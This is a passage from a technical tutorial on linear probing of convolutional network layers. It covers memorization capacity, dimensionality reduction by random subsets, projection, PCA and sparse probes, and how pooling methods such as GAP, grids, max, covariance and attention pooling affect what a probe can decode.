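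The two-class count also understates the freedom of a probe with 1,000 classes. Suppose the features of stage 4, the smallest of the four maps, were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the images had random labels from 1,000 equally large classes. The probe's weights for each class could be the sum of the feature vectors of its 1,280 images. An image's score for its own class would then include the sum of its own squared features, about 100,352. The rest of that score, and all of its score for any other class, would be noise with a standard deviation of √(1,280 × 100,352), or about 11,300. A wrong class would win only if the difference between two such noise terms exceeded 100,352, or 6.3 times the standard deviation of that difference, which has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. With 1.28 million images and 999 wrong classes for each, the expected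 number of errors is about 0.24.

So even this crude probe, without any optimization, would probably reproduce all 1.28 million random labels. It can do this at 12.8 images per feature because each class has only 1,280 images to pick out. Real features are far from independent, which leaves a real probe less freedom, but having more than two images per feature does not rule out memorization.

### What correlated features and penalties change

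Neighboring positions in a feature map are highly redundant. In stage 1, positions are 4 pixels apart but have receptive fields 35 pixels wide, so two neighbors share 31 of their 35 pixel columns. If the feature vectors spanned only r dimensions, r would replace d in the theorem. Losing a fifth of stage 1's dimensions would be enough to reach the threshold of 640,000.

Correlation alone doesn't reduce the number of dimensions, since two features that agree to within 1 percent still span two. Stage 1 computes its 802,816 values from 150,528 pixel values, but its outputs can span more than 150,528 dimensions because the network is nonlinear. Cover proved that the count holds for any fixed set of measurements on the inputs if the measurements are in general position.

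Correlation between features affects how large the probe's weights must be. If images vary along some direction with a standard deviation of 0.01, the probe needs a weight 100 times larger to get the same effect as from a direction with a standard deviation of 1. The L2 penalty on that weight is 10,000 times larger. Standardizing each feature doesn't prevent this, because the difference between two nearly identical features stays small. An L2 penalty therefore confines the probe mostly to directions in which the images differ a lot, and there may be far fewer of these than features.

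The theorem also gives every labeling equal weight, which is unrealistic. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, a post on a pattern recognition blog, makes this objection and concludes that such theories are "almost of no use to pattern recognition". Cover had already excluded "bunching according to category" from the analysis. The objection is fair against using the theorem to predict a probe's accuracy on real classes. But the theorem shows that perfect training accuracy on the whole map of stage 1 is worthless as evidence, because the probe could reach it with almost any two-class labels.

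Real labels are easier to separate than random ones. Candès and Sur proved that logistic regression on normally distributed features has a sharp threshold in the number of images per feature. Below it, a hyperplane almost always separates the classes, and no finite set of weights minimizes the loss. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate in high-dimensional binary response generalized linear models* (2019) extends this result to a broader family of distributions. The threshold is two images per feature for random labels, and it rises as the labels depend more strongly on the features. Without a penalty on the weights, a whole-map probe could therefore lack a finite solution at stage 2 as well.

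### Why held-out accuracy is still informative

A probe that has only memorized its training labels does no better than chance on new images. If a whole-map probe on stage 1 classified 40 percent of held-out images correctly, it would have learned a real relationship between the features and the classes, however many weights it had.

A low held-out score is harder to interpret, because the probe may have had too few training images. In Cover's analysis of generalization, a new point is ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both separate the training points put it in different classes. For random labelings that a hyperplane can separate, nearly all new points are ambiguous when the number of training images, N, is below twice the number of features, d. Above 2d, the ambiguous share approaches d / (N − d). With ImageNet, the share would be nearly 100 percent at stage 1, 46 percent at stage 2, 19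 percent at stage 3 and 9 percent at stage 4.

Real classes form clusters, so a sensible fit classifies many of the ambiguous images correctly. But the training images alone don't determine how the probe classifies them, which also depends on the penalty, the solver and the stopping rule.

A useful check is to refit the probe on a quarter of the training images, then on half. If held-out accuracy is still rising steeply when the probe is trained on all of them, the score reflects the size of the dataset more than the layer.

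### Comparing layers of unequal size

Suppose whole-map probes score 30 percent at one stage and 50 percent at the next. The second stage may make the classes easier to decode, but it also has half as many features and therefore twice as many images per feature. This difference in size could raise or lower the second score relative to the first.

Giving a probe more features can raise its score. The probe can always give an extra feature a weight of zero, so adding features can't increase the lowest possible training loss, and on a large dataset it often improves held-out accuracy too. Hua, Tian and colleagues (2022) raise this problem in their comparison of vision transformers in *Self-supervision through Random Segments with Autoregressive Coding (RandSAC)*. The published probe scores for two of the methods used features from the last four or five blocks, while the others used only the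 last block, and Hua and colleagues note that longer feature vectors tend to give better scores.

More features can also lower a probe's score through overfitting, and early layers are most at risk because they have the largest maps. Size can also weaken the L2 penalty. If a layer contains ten identical copies of a feature, the probe can replace one weight w with ten weights of w/10. The sum of squares falls from w² to w²/10, so the same penalty coefficient λ has a tenth of the effect. Redundant maps weaken the penalty in the same way, but less, and choosing λ separately for each layer corrects for much of this.

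Manifold capacity attempts to measure layers of different sizes on a common scale. An object manifold is the cloud of feature vectors a layer produces for images of one object or class. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) defines capacity as P / d, where P is the largest number of these clouds that a linear classifier can separate using d features. Separating them means dividing them into two groups, as in Cover's theorem. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) sets the limit on P at the point where a hyperplane can still make most of the possible divisions. If each cloud shrinks to a point, the capacity is Cover's two points per dimension.

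Capacity is higher when the clouds are small and low-dimensional and their centers are uncorrelated. In *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, Wakhloo (2022) calculated that, for spherical clouds, correlations between the centers have the same effect as moving the clouds closer together, and correlations between the axes have the same effect as shrinking the clouds.

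Capacity per feature is a good measure of how efficiently a layer uses its features. It doesn't replace probe accuracy, because a large layer with low capacity per feature can still support a more accurate classifier than a small layer with high capacity per feature.

Most researchers shrink the maps before fitting the probe, usually by averaging each channel over its positions. The main alternatives are random subsets, projections and sparse probes.

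### Random subsets

For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio trained each probe on 1,000 randomly chosen features, the same ones for every image. Selecting the features is the only added computation, and it reduces a 1,000-class probe to a million weights, or 4 MB.

The layers had between 4,000 and 426,320 features, so the smallest kept one feature in 4 and the largest one in 426. Alain and Bengio acknowledge that this gives small layers an unfair advantage and write that they had no simple "fair" solution. They consider the results relatively comparable because 13 of the 17 layers had more than 100,000 features. That is reasonable for those 13, but scores from the four smaller layers deserve more caution. Keeping the same fraction of every layer instead would make the dimensions unequal again.

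Sampling the same number of features also loses different information at different depths. In stage 1 of ResNet-50, 1,000 random features work out to about one for every three positions, so the probe receives single filter responses scattered across the image and can seldom combine two filters at the same position. In stage 4, the same number gives about 20 features per position, but the sample misses around 61 percent of the channels entirely. A filter that responds only to dog faces, for example, would probably be left out.

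Richter and colleagues decided against random selection to avoid adding noise to their measurements. Repeating the probe with several random subsets takes little compute and shows how large the noise is. But repetition doesn't remove the bias from treating large and small layers unequally.

### Random projection

A random projection replaces the features with k randomly weighted sums, each taken over every position and channel.

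The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma gives a sufficient value of k. For any n points and any ε between 0 and 1, there is a linear map to k dimensions that keeps every squared distance between two points within a factor of 1 ± ε, provided that

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

For the 1.28 million ImageNet images, ln n is about 14.06. With a tolerance of 10 percent, the bound is 56.25 / 0.004667, or about 12,050 dimensions. With a tolerance of 20 percent, it is about 3,250. If k is 1.5 times the bound, a map with random, normally distributed weights almost certainly works.

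The original number of features doesn't appear in the formula, so the same k works for all four stages. That makes random projection useful for comparing layers, because every probe can have the same number of inputs with the same guarantee.

A dense matrix that projects 802,816 features down to 12,050 has 9.7 billion entries and takes up 39 GB, twelve times as much as the probe it was meant to avoid. A program can regenerate the matrix from a fixed random seed instead of storing it, and using a mostly zero matrix reduces the computation.

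The lemma guarantees that random projection roughly preserves distances between images, but small differences between classes can still be lost. If two classes differ only in a faint texture that accounts for 1 percent of the squared distance between their images, a tolerance of 10 percent can hide the difference completely. Random projection is therefore more likely to lose properties that have only a small effect on the activations, even if a probe on the whole map could decode them.

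### Principal components over channels

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most and keeps only the leading ones. On flattened maps from stage 1, this would require a covariance matrix of 802,816 × 802,816 entries, or 2.6 TB. Richter and colleagues avoid this by treating each position of each image as a separate sample, described only by its channels. This reduces the covariance matrix for stage 1 to 256 × 256 entries. The resulting projection multiplies the channels at every position by the same matrix, which is a 1×1 convolution.

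PCA over channels reduces the number of channels but keeps every position. To bring stage 1 down to about 10,000 features, it would have to keep only 3 of the 256 channel dimensions at each of the 3,136 positions. Stage 4 has only 49 positions, so it could keep 204 of 2,048 dimensions for about the same total. In early layers, PCA over channels is therefore useful only if the number of positions is also reduced.

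PCA also ranks directions by variance without using the labels, so a direction it ranks low may still matter a great deal for separating the classes. Richter and colleagues tested how much accuracy depends on such directions with what they call projected networks. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in the usual way. At test time, they projected the output of every hidden layer onto its leading principal components, keeping just enough to account for a chosen share of that layer's variance.

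These are the results for VGG19, a network without skip connections, averaged over 40 training runs:

| Variance kept in each layer | Dimensions kept, all layers combined | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 1,841 | None detectable |
| 99.8% | 1,318 | 1.1 |
| 99.6% | 1,074 | 7.7 |
| 99% | 765 | 36.4 |
| 98% | 556 | 61.8 |

VGG19 kept its accuracy with about 1,841 of its 5,860 channel dimensions, summed over all layers. More than two thirds of the dimensions were dispensable, so the network needs far fewer directions than it has channels.

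The same table shows the risk of choosing components by variance. Accuracy fell by 36 points when the share of variance kept in each layer dropped from 99.95 to 99 percent. Richter and colleagues mention that SVCCA, a popular method for comparing layers, uses a 99 percent cutoff.

A probe would probably lose much less than this. The experiment projected every layer at once, so each layer received inputs that earlier projections had already distorted. With 99 percent of the variance kept, VGG13, which has fewer layers, lost only 1.8 points, while ResNet-18 lost 8.1. A probe uses a single projected layer and is trained on the projected activations, whereas the later layers of a projected network keep the weights they learned on the original activations.

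For a probe, it's safer to choose the number of components by validation accuracy than by a fixed share of variance. The components should come from the probe's training images only.

### Learned and low-rank projections

A researcher can also learn the projection together with the probe, instead of projecting at random or by variance. The weight matrix W becomes a product UV, where V reduces the d features to r numbers and U turns these into class scores. The probe is still a linear classifier, but its weight matrix has rank at most r.

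For 1,000 classes, this takes r × (d + 1,000) weights. With r = 10, the probe on stage 1 shrinks from 803 million weights to 8 million. At r = 999, the two factors together need as many weights as the full matrix. Alain and Bengio consider learning the projection "probably a worse idea than it sounds" because it can take more storage than the probe.

Fitting U and V together is no longer a convex problem, so the final loss can depend on the starting weights. A small r also forces all the classes to share a few directions, so a layer with 1,000 well-separated classes could score poorly with r = 10 even if a full linear probe would do well. Since V is trained on the labels, it can also overfit, like the rest of the probe.

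Another low-rank design gives each class one weight per position and one per channel, and multiplies the two to get the weight of each feature. At stage 1 this takes 3,136 + 256 = 3,392 weights per class instead of 802,816. The probe can learn to weight the center of the image more than the edges, but it must apply the same pattern of positions to every channel, so it can't weight sky features more at the top and grass features more at the bottom.

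A projection can also come from a different task. In their study of image generation, Calvo-González and colleagues took a vision transformer's 16×16 grid of positions, each with 1,024 values, and compressed every 4×4 block into 1,024 numbers. They tried four linear maps, averaged each map's output over the image, and measured ImageNet accuracy with a linear probe and with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which assigns an image the class of the most similar training images.

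| Map applied to each block | Linear probe | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 85.33 | 76.00 |
| Random projection | 84.21 | 75.68 |
| PCA | 83.77 | 76.39 |
| Learned for reconstructing images | 80.80 | 63.22 |

The first row is effectively a baseline. Averaging the averages of equal-sized blocks gives the average of the whole grid, so this map removes nothing that the final averaging would have kept. Without compression, the linear probe scored 85.31.

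In the other rows, the map trained to reconstruct images did worst on both measures, so a projection that suits one purpose can discard information a probe needs. Random projection slightly beat PCA on the linear probe, even though PCA is designed to keep as much variance as possible.

Richter and colleagues found the reverse in their projected networks, which lost less accuracy with principal components than with random subspaces of the same size. The results may differ because the later layers of a trained network need inputs close to the original activations, to which PCA gives the best linear approximation, while a new probe can adapt to any projection that leaves the classes separable. This explanation is tentative because the networks and datasets also differ.

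### Sparse probes

An L1 penalty selects features by setting most of the probe's weights to zero. If only a few features matter, the number of images needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the total number of features. The natural logarithm of 802,816 is less than 14, so sparsity can in principle make a map with that many features manageable.

A sparsity penalty saves little computation during the fit, because the solver has to read all the features before it can discard any. The selection can also be arbitrary. When two neighboring positions carry almost the same value, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different training set can reverse the choice. The surviving weights are therefore poor evidence of which positions matter.

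Sparse probes suit properties that depend on a few fixed positions, such as whether a photograph has a date stamp in one corner. They work poorly for object classes because an object such as a dog can appear anywhere in a photograph. The filters that detect it respond at different positions in different images, so a probe on the flattened map needs small weights at thousands of positions, which an L1 penalty discourages.

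## How pooling changes what the probe can see

Pooling shrinks a feature map by summarizing many positions in one number. Most probing studies use it to keep the probe small, but it also determines which properties the probe can detect. For example, a classifier given only a channel's average cannot determine whether the filter fired at the top or bottom of a photograph.

### Averaging as weight sharing

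Write h(p, c) for the value of channel c at position p, and P for the number of positions. A probe on the flattened map gives class y the score

s_y = Σₚ Σ_c W_y(p, c) × h(p, c) + b_y.

Global average pooling (GAP) replaces each channel by its mean over all positions. A probe on these means, with one weight V_y(c) per channel, computes

s_y = Σ_c V_y(c) × [(1/P) Σₚ h(p, c)] + b_y = Σₚ Σ_c [V_y(c)/P] × h(p, c) + b_y.

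A GAP probe with weights V_y(c) is equivalent to a flattened probe with W_y(p, c) = V_y(c)/P, where P is the number of positions, so it must use the same weight at every position of a channel. At stage 4 of ResNet-50, this leaves 2,048 free weights per class out of 100,352.

Average grid pooling divides the feature map into cells and averages each channel within each cell, so the probe's weights for a channel must be equal within a cell but can differ between cells. It is equivalent to global average pooling (GAP) when the grid has one cell, and to flattening when it has one cell per position.

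Two grids are nested if every cell of the coarser grid consists of whole cells of the finer one. On the 56×56 map of stage 1, the following chain is nested:

| Readout | Cell size in positions | Features |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | 56×56 | 256 |
| 2×2 grid | 28×28 | 1,024 |
| 4×4 grid | 14×14 | 4,096 |
| 8×8 grid | 7×7 | 16,384 |
| Flattened map | 1×1 | 802,816 |

Each probe in the chain can compute everything the one above it can, so the lowest possible training loss cannot rise from one row to the next. An L2 penalty of fixed strength doesn't change this if the features aren't standardized, because spreading one weight over several cells lowers the sum of squares. This provides a check on the solver, since a rise in training loss from GAP to a nested grid means that at least one fit has not converged.

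Many pairs of grids are not nested. On the same map, a 7×7 grid has cells 8 positions wide and an 8×8 grid has cells 7 positions wide, so neither probe can reproduce the other.

Overlapping cells also prevent a probe on a finer grid from imitating a GAP probe. PyTorch's adaptive average pooling lets neighboring windows overlap when the sizes don't divide evenly. To get four windows from the 7 columns of stage 4, it uses columns 1–2, 2–4, 4–6 and 6–7. Imitating GAP would require equal total weight on all seven columns. Column 1 appears only in the first window, so it fixes that window's weight. The first window then gives column 2 its full share, so the second window must have zero weight. But column 3 appears only in the second window, so it gets no weight. A 4×4 probe on stage 4 could therefore have a higher training loss than a GAP probe, though the difference is probably small. Cells of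 unequal size don't cause this problem as long as they don't overlap.

Held-out accuracy can rise or fall along the chain, depending on whether the class is related to position.

### Left or right, and anywhere

Suppose one channel of stage 3's 14×14 map fires on the left for class A and on the right for class B. In each image, it is 9.8 at one position and zero at the other 195. Its mean is 9.8/196 = 0.05 for every image, so a GAP probe gets the same input for both classes and can't do better than chance. In a 2×2 grid, each cell averages 49 positions, and the cell with the active position has a mean of 0.2. A probe with a weight of +1 on the two left cells and −1 on the two right cells scores every class A image 0.2 and every class B image −0.2.

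Now suppose class A means "contains a dog", and a dog-detecting channel in stage 4 is 1 at whichever of the 49 positions the dog occupies and 0 everywhere else. The channel's mean is 1/49 with a dog and 0 without, so a GAP probe can learn the rule from one image of each class.

A flattened probe has 49 separate weights for this channel and can learn each one only from images with a dog at that position. If the dog is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability that none of n dog images has a dog at a given position is (48/49)ⁿ, which is 36 percent for 49 images. An L2 penalty keeps the weights for the missed positions at zero, so the probe fails to detect dogs there in new images. Its accuracy is 100 percent on the training images but only 82 percent on new images, half of which contain dogs. Covering all 49 positions takes about 219 dog images on average.

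More data would let the flattened probe match the GAP probe here but never beat it. Since every position is equally likely, shuffling the flattened probe's weights among positions doesn't change its expected loss. The loss is convex, so averaging the weights over all shuffles can't increase the expected loss, and the averaged probe has the same weights at every position, as a GAP probe does.

Real photographs fall between the two cases. Photographers tend to center their subjects, and sky is usually at the top, so position carries some information about the class. A grid probe adds only the freedom to weight cells differently, so any gain over GAP by a converged grid probe on a large dataset must come from where channels activate.

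### Max pooling

Max pooling keeps the largest value in each cell instead of the average. The maximum isn't a linear function of the values, so a linear probe on max-pooled features generally can't be rewritten as a linear probe on the unpooled features, as a probe on averages can.

Max pooling can let a linear probe separate classes that it can't separate on the flattened map. For example, a channel with two positions might have values (2, 0) or (0, 2) in class A and (1, 1) in class B. The maximum is 2 for class A and 1 for class B, so a probe on the maximum can separate them. A linear probe on the flattened map can't, because (1, 1) is the midpoint between the two class A maps and its score must lie halfway between theirs. Average pooling fails too, since every mean is 1, but it does distinguish (1, 0) from (1, 1), which have the same maximum.

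Max pooling works well for detecting small objects. If the dog detector has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each position, the noise in the mean of 49 positions has a standard deviation of 0.1/7, or about 0.014. The dog raises the mean by only 0.020, so the best threshold on the mean gives the correct answer about 76 percent of the time. The maximum is around 0.22 without a dog and around 1 with a dog, so a threshold of 0.6 on the maximum makes almost no errors.

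Generalized mean pooling raises each value to a power g, averages the results, and takes the g-th root. With g = 1 it is the same as average pooling, and as g grows it approaches max pooling.

A high score on max-pooled features shows that the property is linearly decodable from the maxima. It may not be linearly decodable from the feature map itself, because max pooling is nonlinear and can make a property linearly decodable that wasn't before. The same applies to any other nonlinear summary of the feature map.

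### Equal numbers of features

*Split-Brain Autoencoders* (Zhang, Isola and Efros, 2016) shrank AlexNet's maps so that each layer gave its probe about 9,000 features. This was meant to reduce the effect of differences in map size, since AlexNet's first layer has almost seven times as many features as its fifth. The AlexNet accuracies for ImageNet and Places quoted earlier also come from this paper's measurements.

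| AlexNet layer | Feature map | Resized map | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55×55×96 | 10×10×96 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 27×27×256 | 6×6×256 | 9,216 |
| 3 and 4 | 13×13×384 | 5×5×384 | 9,600 |
| 5 | 13×13×256 | 6×6×256 | 9,216 |

Zhang and colleagues resized the maps by bilinear interpolation, which in its plain form computes each new value from the four nearest old ones. Shrinking 55×55 positions to 10×10 this way uses at most 400 of the 3,025 positions. Goyal and colleagues kept the same sizes but averaged over windows that together cover nearly the whole map. Their scores for an ImageNet-trained AlexNet were within 1.7 points of Zhang's at every layer, so the choice of method seems to matter little at this size.

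*A Critical Analysis of Self-Supervision* (Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2019) used the same feature counts with max pooling. It warns that such technical details shift accuracy by a few percentage points, and that earlier studies used slightly different setups. Small differences between published scores are therefore weak evidence about the networks.

Equal feature counts also don't guarantee a fair comparison between networks. Zhang and colleagues compared their network with several others, including a jigsaw solver by Noroozi and Favaro. The jigsaw solver moved its first filters 2 pixels at a time instead of 4, so all its convolutional maps had about four times as many positions. It had the same number of weights but needed 5.6 times the memory and 7.4 times the running time. It scored higher than the network of Zhang and colleagues at layer 1 (19.2 to 17.7 percent) and layer 2 (30.1 to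 29.3), and lower at the other three. Resizing gave both probes inputs of the same size, but the jigsaw solver's inputs came from denser maps. Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear how this affects the features, so the small leads at layers 1 and 2 may have nothing to do with the jigsaw training.

For ResNet-50, the square grids that give closest to 9,000 features are 6×6, 4×4, 3×3 and 2×2. Goyal and colleagues used these grids. The table compares them with a 4×4 grid at every stage.

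| Stage | Grid for about 9,000 features | Features | Image pixels per cell | Features with a 4×4 grid | Features with GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6×6 | 9,216 | 37×37 | 4,096 | 256 |
| 2 | 4×4 | 8,192 | 56×56 | 8,192 | 512 |
| 3 | 3×3 | 9,216 | 75×75 | 16,384 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 2×2 | 8,192 | 112×112 | 32,768 | 2,048 |

No choice of grid can give every stage both the same number of features and the same spatial detail, because the number of channels changes between stages. Matching the number of features makes the grid coarser with depth, so a probe on stage 1 can locate a response three times as precisely as one on stage 4. A fixed 4×4 grid gives every stage the same spatial detail, with cells that correspond to 56×56 input pixels, but the number of features doubles at each stage.

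The windows used by Goyal and colleagues overlap most at stage 4, where each of the four windows covers 6×6 of the 7×7 positions and side-by-side windows share 30 of their 36 positions. The four averages are nearly the same, so this probe gets little more information about position than a GAP probe.

Alain and Bengio, who used global average pooling, also probed an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 for the ImageNet classes, so comparing the two sets of scores gives a rough idea of how much pooling matters.

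| Stage | GAP (Alain and Bengio) | About 9,000 features (Goyal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 69% | 75.5% |

The two groups trained or obtained their networks separately and fitted their probes differently, which could easily account for the 6.5-point difference at stage 4 but is unlikely to explain the 21-point difference at stage 1. Most of the stage 1 difference probably comes from information about position, which GAP discards. Stage 1 looks almost useless for recognizing objects when probed with GAP, but a linear probe on a 6×6 grid from the same stage classifies a third of the images correctly among 1,000 classes.

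The GAP score measures how well ResNet-50's own final step would work at this depth, but it doesn't capture everything a linear classifier could extract from the stage.

### Comparing grid sizes

Richter and colleagues tested the effect of grid size directly. They suspected that GAP would distort the scores of early layers, where each position's receptive field covers only a small patch of the image. Networks normally apply GAP only to their last map, which has few positions, each covering much of the image.

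The experiments used two ResNet-18 networks, one adapted to 32×32 images and the other the original version for 224×224 images. These networks were chosen because their accuracy keeps improving up to the last layers. The damage from pooling would be harder to interpret in a network whose late layers merely pass on a finished answer. Every layer's map was shrunk to at most n positions per side, for each n from 1 to 7, and a probe was fitted each time. This was done once with average pooling and once with nearest-neighbor downsampling, which keeps the value at one position and discards its neighbors.

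Reducing feature maps to smaller grids lowered probe accuracy throughout the network, especially in early layers. One sentence in the appendix states the opposite, but the figure caption and surrounding explanation both support this result. With average pooling, the curve of accuracy across layers largely kept its shape even at 1×1 (global average pooling). Nearest-neighbor downsampling gave similar curves on larger grids, but that shape disappeared at 1×1.

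This failure makes sense because a single position covers so little of the image. In stage 1 of ResNet-50, for example, its receptive field is 35×35 pixels, or 2.4 percent of the image. That area misses the subject of most photographs, whereas global average pooling at least includes a contribution from every patch.

Richter and colleagues chose 4×4 average pooling because it kept computation manageable and gave curves of nearly the same shape as larger grids did. They present the results only as plots, so it's hard to say how many points of accuracy the 4×4 grid loses. The comparison supports using global average pooling (GAP) or a 4×4 grid to see where accuracy rises in a network, but an early layer's GAP score may be lower than the best a linear classifier could achieve there.

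Richter and colleagues had ruled out random subsets of features beforehand, so the comparison didn't include them. Their paper *Size Matters* nevertheless cites this work for the claim that random subsampling introduces artifacts. The artifacts in the published plots come from keeping a single position.

### Standard deviation and covariance

A channel's mean does not capture how its values vary across the image. A channel that is moderately active everywhere can have the same mean as one that is very active in a few places. The probe can distinguish them if it also receives each channel's standard deviation or maximum.

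Covariance pooling also records which channels fire together. Suppose one channel detects horizontal lines and another detects vertical lines, and each is 1 at half the positions and 0 at the rest. In checked fabric they fire at the same positions, and in a patchwork of two striped fabrics they never do. Both channels have a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a maximum of 1 in both fabrics, but their covariance is 0.25 for the checks and −0.25 for the patchwork. If the positions vary randomly from image to image, the flattened probe with the lowest cross-entropy also gives both fabrics a probability of one half, because each feature has the same average value in both classes.

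In *From Pixels to Patches*, Corley, Robinson and colleagues (2026) compared such summaries on 27,000 satellite image patches of 64×64 pixels, in ten land-cover classes such as forest and residential areas. Three published models supplied 64 or 128 values for every pixel, and a linear probe classified each patch from a summary of its pixels. They split the patches into training and test sets either at random or by longitude, which put the test patches in different places from the training patches. The accuracies (in percent) are averages over the three models.

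| Summary of each channel | Features per channel | Random split | Geographic split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1 | 93.6 | 85.7 |
| Mean | 1 | 96.0 | 87.3 |
| Maximum | 1 | 93.2 | 88.9 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 2 | 96.6 | 89.7 |
| Mean and maximum | 2 | 96.4 | 91.8 |
| Covariance with every channel | 32.5 or 64.5 | 97.1 | 92.8 |
| Minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation | 4 | 96.8 | 93.0 |

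The four-part summary beat the mean by less than a point on the random split, but by almost six points on the geographic split. With a random split, many test patches lie close to training patches, so even a crude summary can do well by matching them. Comparing pooling methods on test images that closely resemble the training images may therefore miss a real difference.

These results may not carry over to convolutional networks. The three models are general-purpose satellite models rather than convolutional image classifiers, and one of them, Tessera, encodes each pixel independently of its neighbors. Land cover is also unusually well suited to summaries that ignore position, because a forest looks much the same whichever way the patch is shifted.

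Covariance pooling produces very large feature vectors in networks with many channels. D channels give D(D + 1)/2 features, which is 32,896 at stage 1 of ResNet-50 and about 2.1 million at stage 4. The stage 4 figure is 21 times the size of the unpooled, flattened map. Reducing each stage to 128 channels first, for example with PCA over channels, would lower the count to 8,256 features per stage.

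None of these summaries solves the left-or-right problem, because the mean, maximum, standard deviation and covariance over a whole map stay the same if its positions are rearranged. Computing them within the cells of a grid would help, but it would multiply the number of features again.

### Attention pooling

Attention pooling learns which positions to include in the average. In its simplest form, it has a learned vector q, called the query, with one entry per channel. If hₚ is the list of channel values at position p, the pooled features are

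z = Σₚ aₚ hₚ, with aₚ = exp(q · hₚ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ).

The weights aₚ add up to 1 and are largest where the channels match the query. If q is zero, all the weights are 1/P and the result is GAP. In the noise-free dog example, a query of 5 on the dog channel gives the dog's position a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 48), or 0.76, which raises the pooled value of that channel from 0.02 to 0.76.

The largest reported gains come from models that were not trained to produce useful averages. *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) cites a 17-point gain from an attentive probe on Kinetics-400, a dataset of human action videos. The model was V-JEPA, a transformer trained to predict the features of hidden parts of a video. The suggested reason is that this training does not push the model toward linearly separable features.

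Similarly, *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* (2025) reports that linear probes on averaged features did poorly for transformers trained to fill in hidden parts of sound spectrograms, while attentive probes did notably better. A third method compares each position with learned prototypes of the classes. It outperformed the attentive probe on a model trained on bird sounds, with about a fifth of the parameters, but did worse than the attentive probe on a model trained on general audio.

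All these encoders are transformers. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) describes GAP as the standard for convolutional networks, but mentions SimPool, which replaces it with trainable attention in both kinds of network. Attention would probably help a network like ResNet-50 less, at least at stage 4, because the network's training directly rewards channel averages that a linear classifier can use. Training doesn't directly reward such averages at earlier stages, so attention might help more there.

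An attentive probe is a weaker test of what a layer encodes linearly than a linear probe is, because its output isn't linear in the feature map and fitting it isn't a convex problem. Some versions are also much larger. The one in the bird study transforms the channels with two learned D×D matrices before pooling, so with C classes it has 2D² + (C + 1)D + C parameters in total. For the ImageNet classes at stage 4, that is 10.4 million, compared with 2.0 million for a GAP probe. The facial expression study adds further nonlinearity by putting a multi-layer network after the pooling. A gain from attention therefore shows that a trained readout can find the property, but not that the property is linearly decodable from the layer.

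### How position survives averaging

Channel averages can together reveal where activity occurred if different channels fire in different places, even though a single channel's average doesn't show where that channel fired.

A filter's weights are the same everywhere, but one way a network can still tell places apart is through zero padding. Consider a row of pixels that all have the value 1 and a filter that subtracts each pixel's left neighbor from the pixel itself. The result is 1 − 1 = 0 everywhere except at the left edge, where the neighbor is a padding zero and the result is 1. Later 3×3 filters can each move this edge marker one position inward, so three in sequence can carry it from the edge of a 7×7 map to the center.

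A further filter can combine the marker with an object detector. The channel ReLU(object + marker − 1), where both inputs are 0 or 1, is active only where the object is present and the marker indicates the left side. With a second such channel for the right, GAP gives a nonzero average in the first channel when the object is on the left and in the second when it is on the right. A GAP probe can then tell left from right, which it couldn't do with the object detector alone.

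Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, showed that networks can learn to retain position through global average pooling. They placed small CIFAR-10 photographs in one cell of a black 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7 grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the cell. The network's last convolution had one channel per cell, and the channel averages served as the scores for the cells. It identified every cell correctly on all three grids. In a second version, they randomly shuffled the channel averages before a final linear layer, and accuracy with zero padding fell to 78.8, 37.8 and 21.4 percent. When they trained the same two designs to recognize the objects instead, shuffling reduced accuracy much less, by about 9 to 12 points. They conclude that position depends mainly on the order of the channels, while object class depends on it much less.

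The experiment shows that GAP can preserve position information, but not how much of it the GAP output of an ordinary classifier contains, since these networks were trained to report location. The result also isn't specific to zero padding. Networks that filled the border by mirroring or repeating the edge values located the photograph perfectly too, probably because any padding rule treats the edge differently from the interior.

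Some evidence comes from networks trained for other tasks. Islam and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which a small trained readout recovered position from many stages of a frozen network. Zero padding was a significant cause of the position information. They also report recovering position from channel averages in networks trained for image classification and segmentation.

In another of their experiments, a ResNet-18 trained on the 32×32 photographs of CIFAR-100 predicted the same class only 70.1 percent of the time after a random shift of up to 8 pixels. Training it to give two crops of the same photograph similar channel averages raised this to 85.6 percent, with no change in accuracy. On ImageNet, where 8 pixels are a much smaller part of the image, the same training raised consistency only from 89.5 to 90.2 percent. Padding isn't the only possible cause of the changed predictions,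 since a shift also changes what is visible at the edges and which pixels a strided filter lands on.

A property may depend on position even if a linear probe can detect it after global average pooling (GAP). If most indoor photographs in a dataset have a window on the left, the averages could reflect the window's location as well as its presence. A simple test is to probe the same averages for an object's horizontal position. If that probe succeeds, any other probe on those averages can use position too.

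### Choosing a pooling method

When the role of position is unknown, it's best to fit both a GAP probe and a probe on a nested grid at each tap point. This doesn't require running the network twice. If the cells don't overlap, the GAP features are the average of the saved cell values, weighted by cell size. For all of ImageNet, 4×4 grids at the four stages of ResNet-50 take up about 315 GB, compared with 7.7 TB for the full feature maps.

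| Question | Pooling | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| How well would the network classify if its final step came right after this layer? | GAP | Underestimates what a linear probe could read from early layers |
| Does the property depend on rough position? | GAP and a nested average grid, compared | The grid needs more training images |
| How do layers compare with equally large probes? | Average grids with about 9,000 features | Spatial detail falls with depth |
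| How do layers compare at equal spatial detail? | The same grid at every layer, such as 4×4 | Later layers have more features |
| Does a small object appear anywhere in the image? | Max pooling | Not linear in the feature map, and ignores how often a channel fires |
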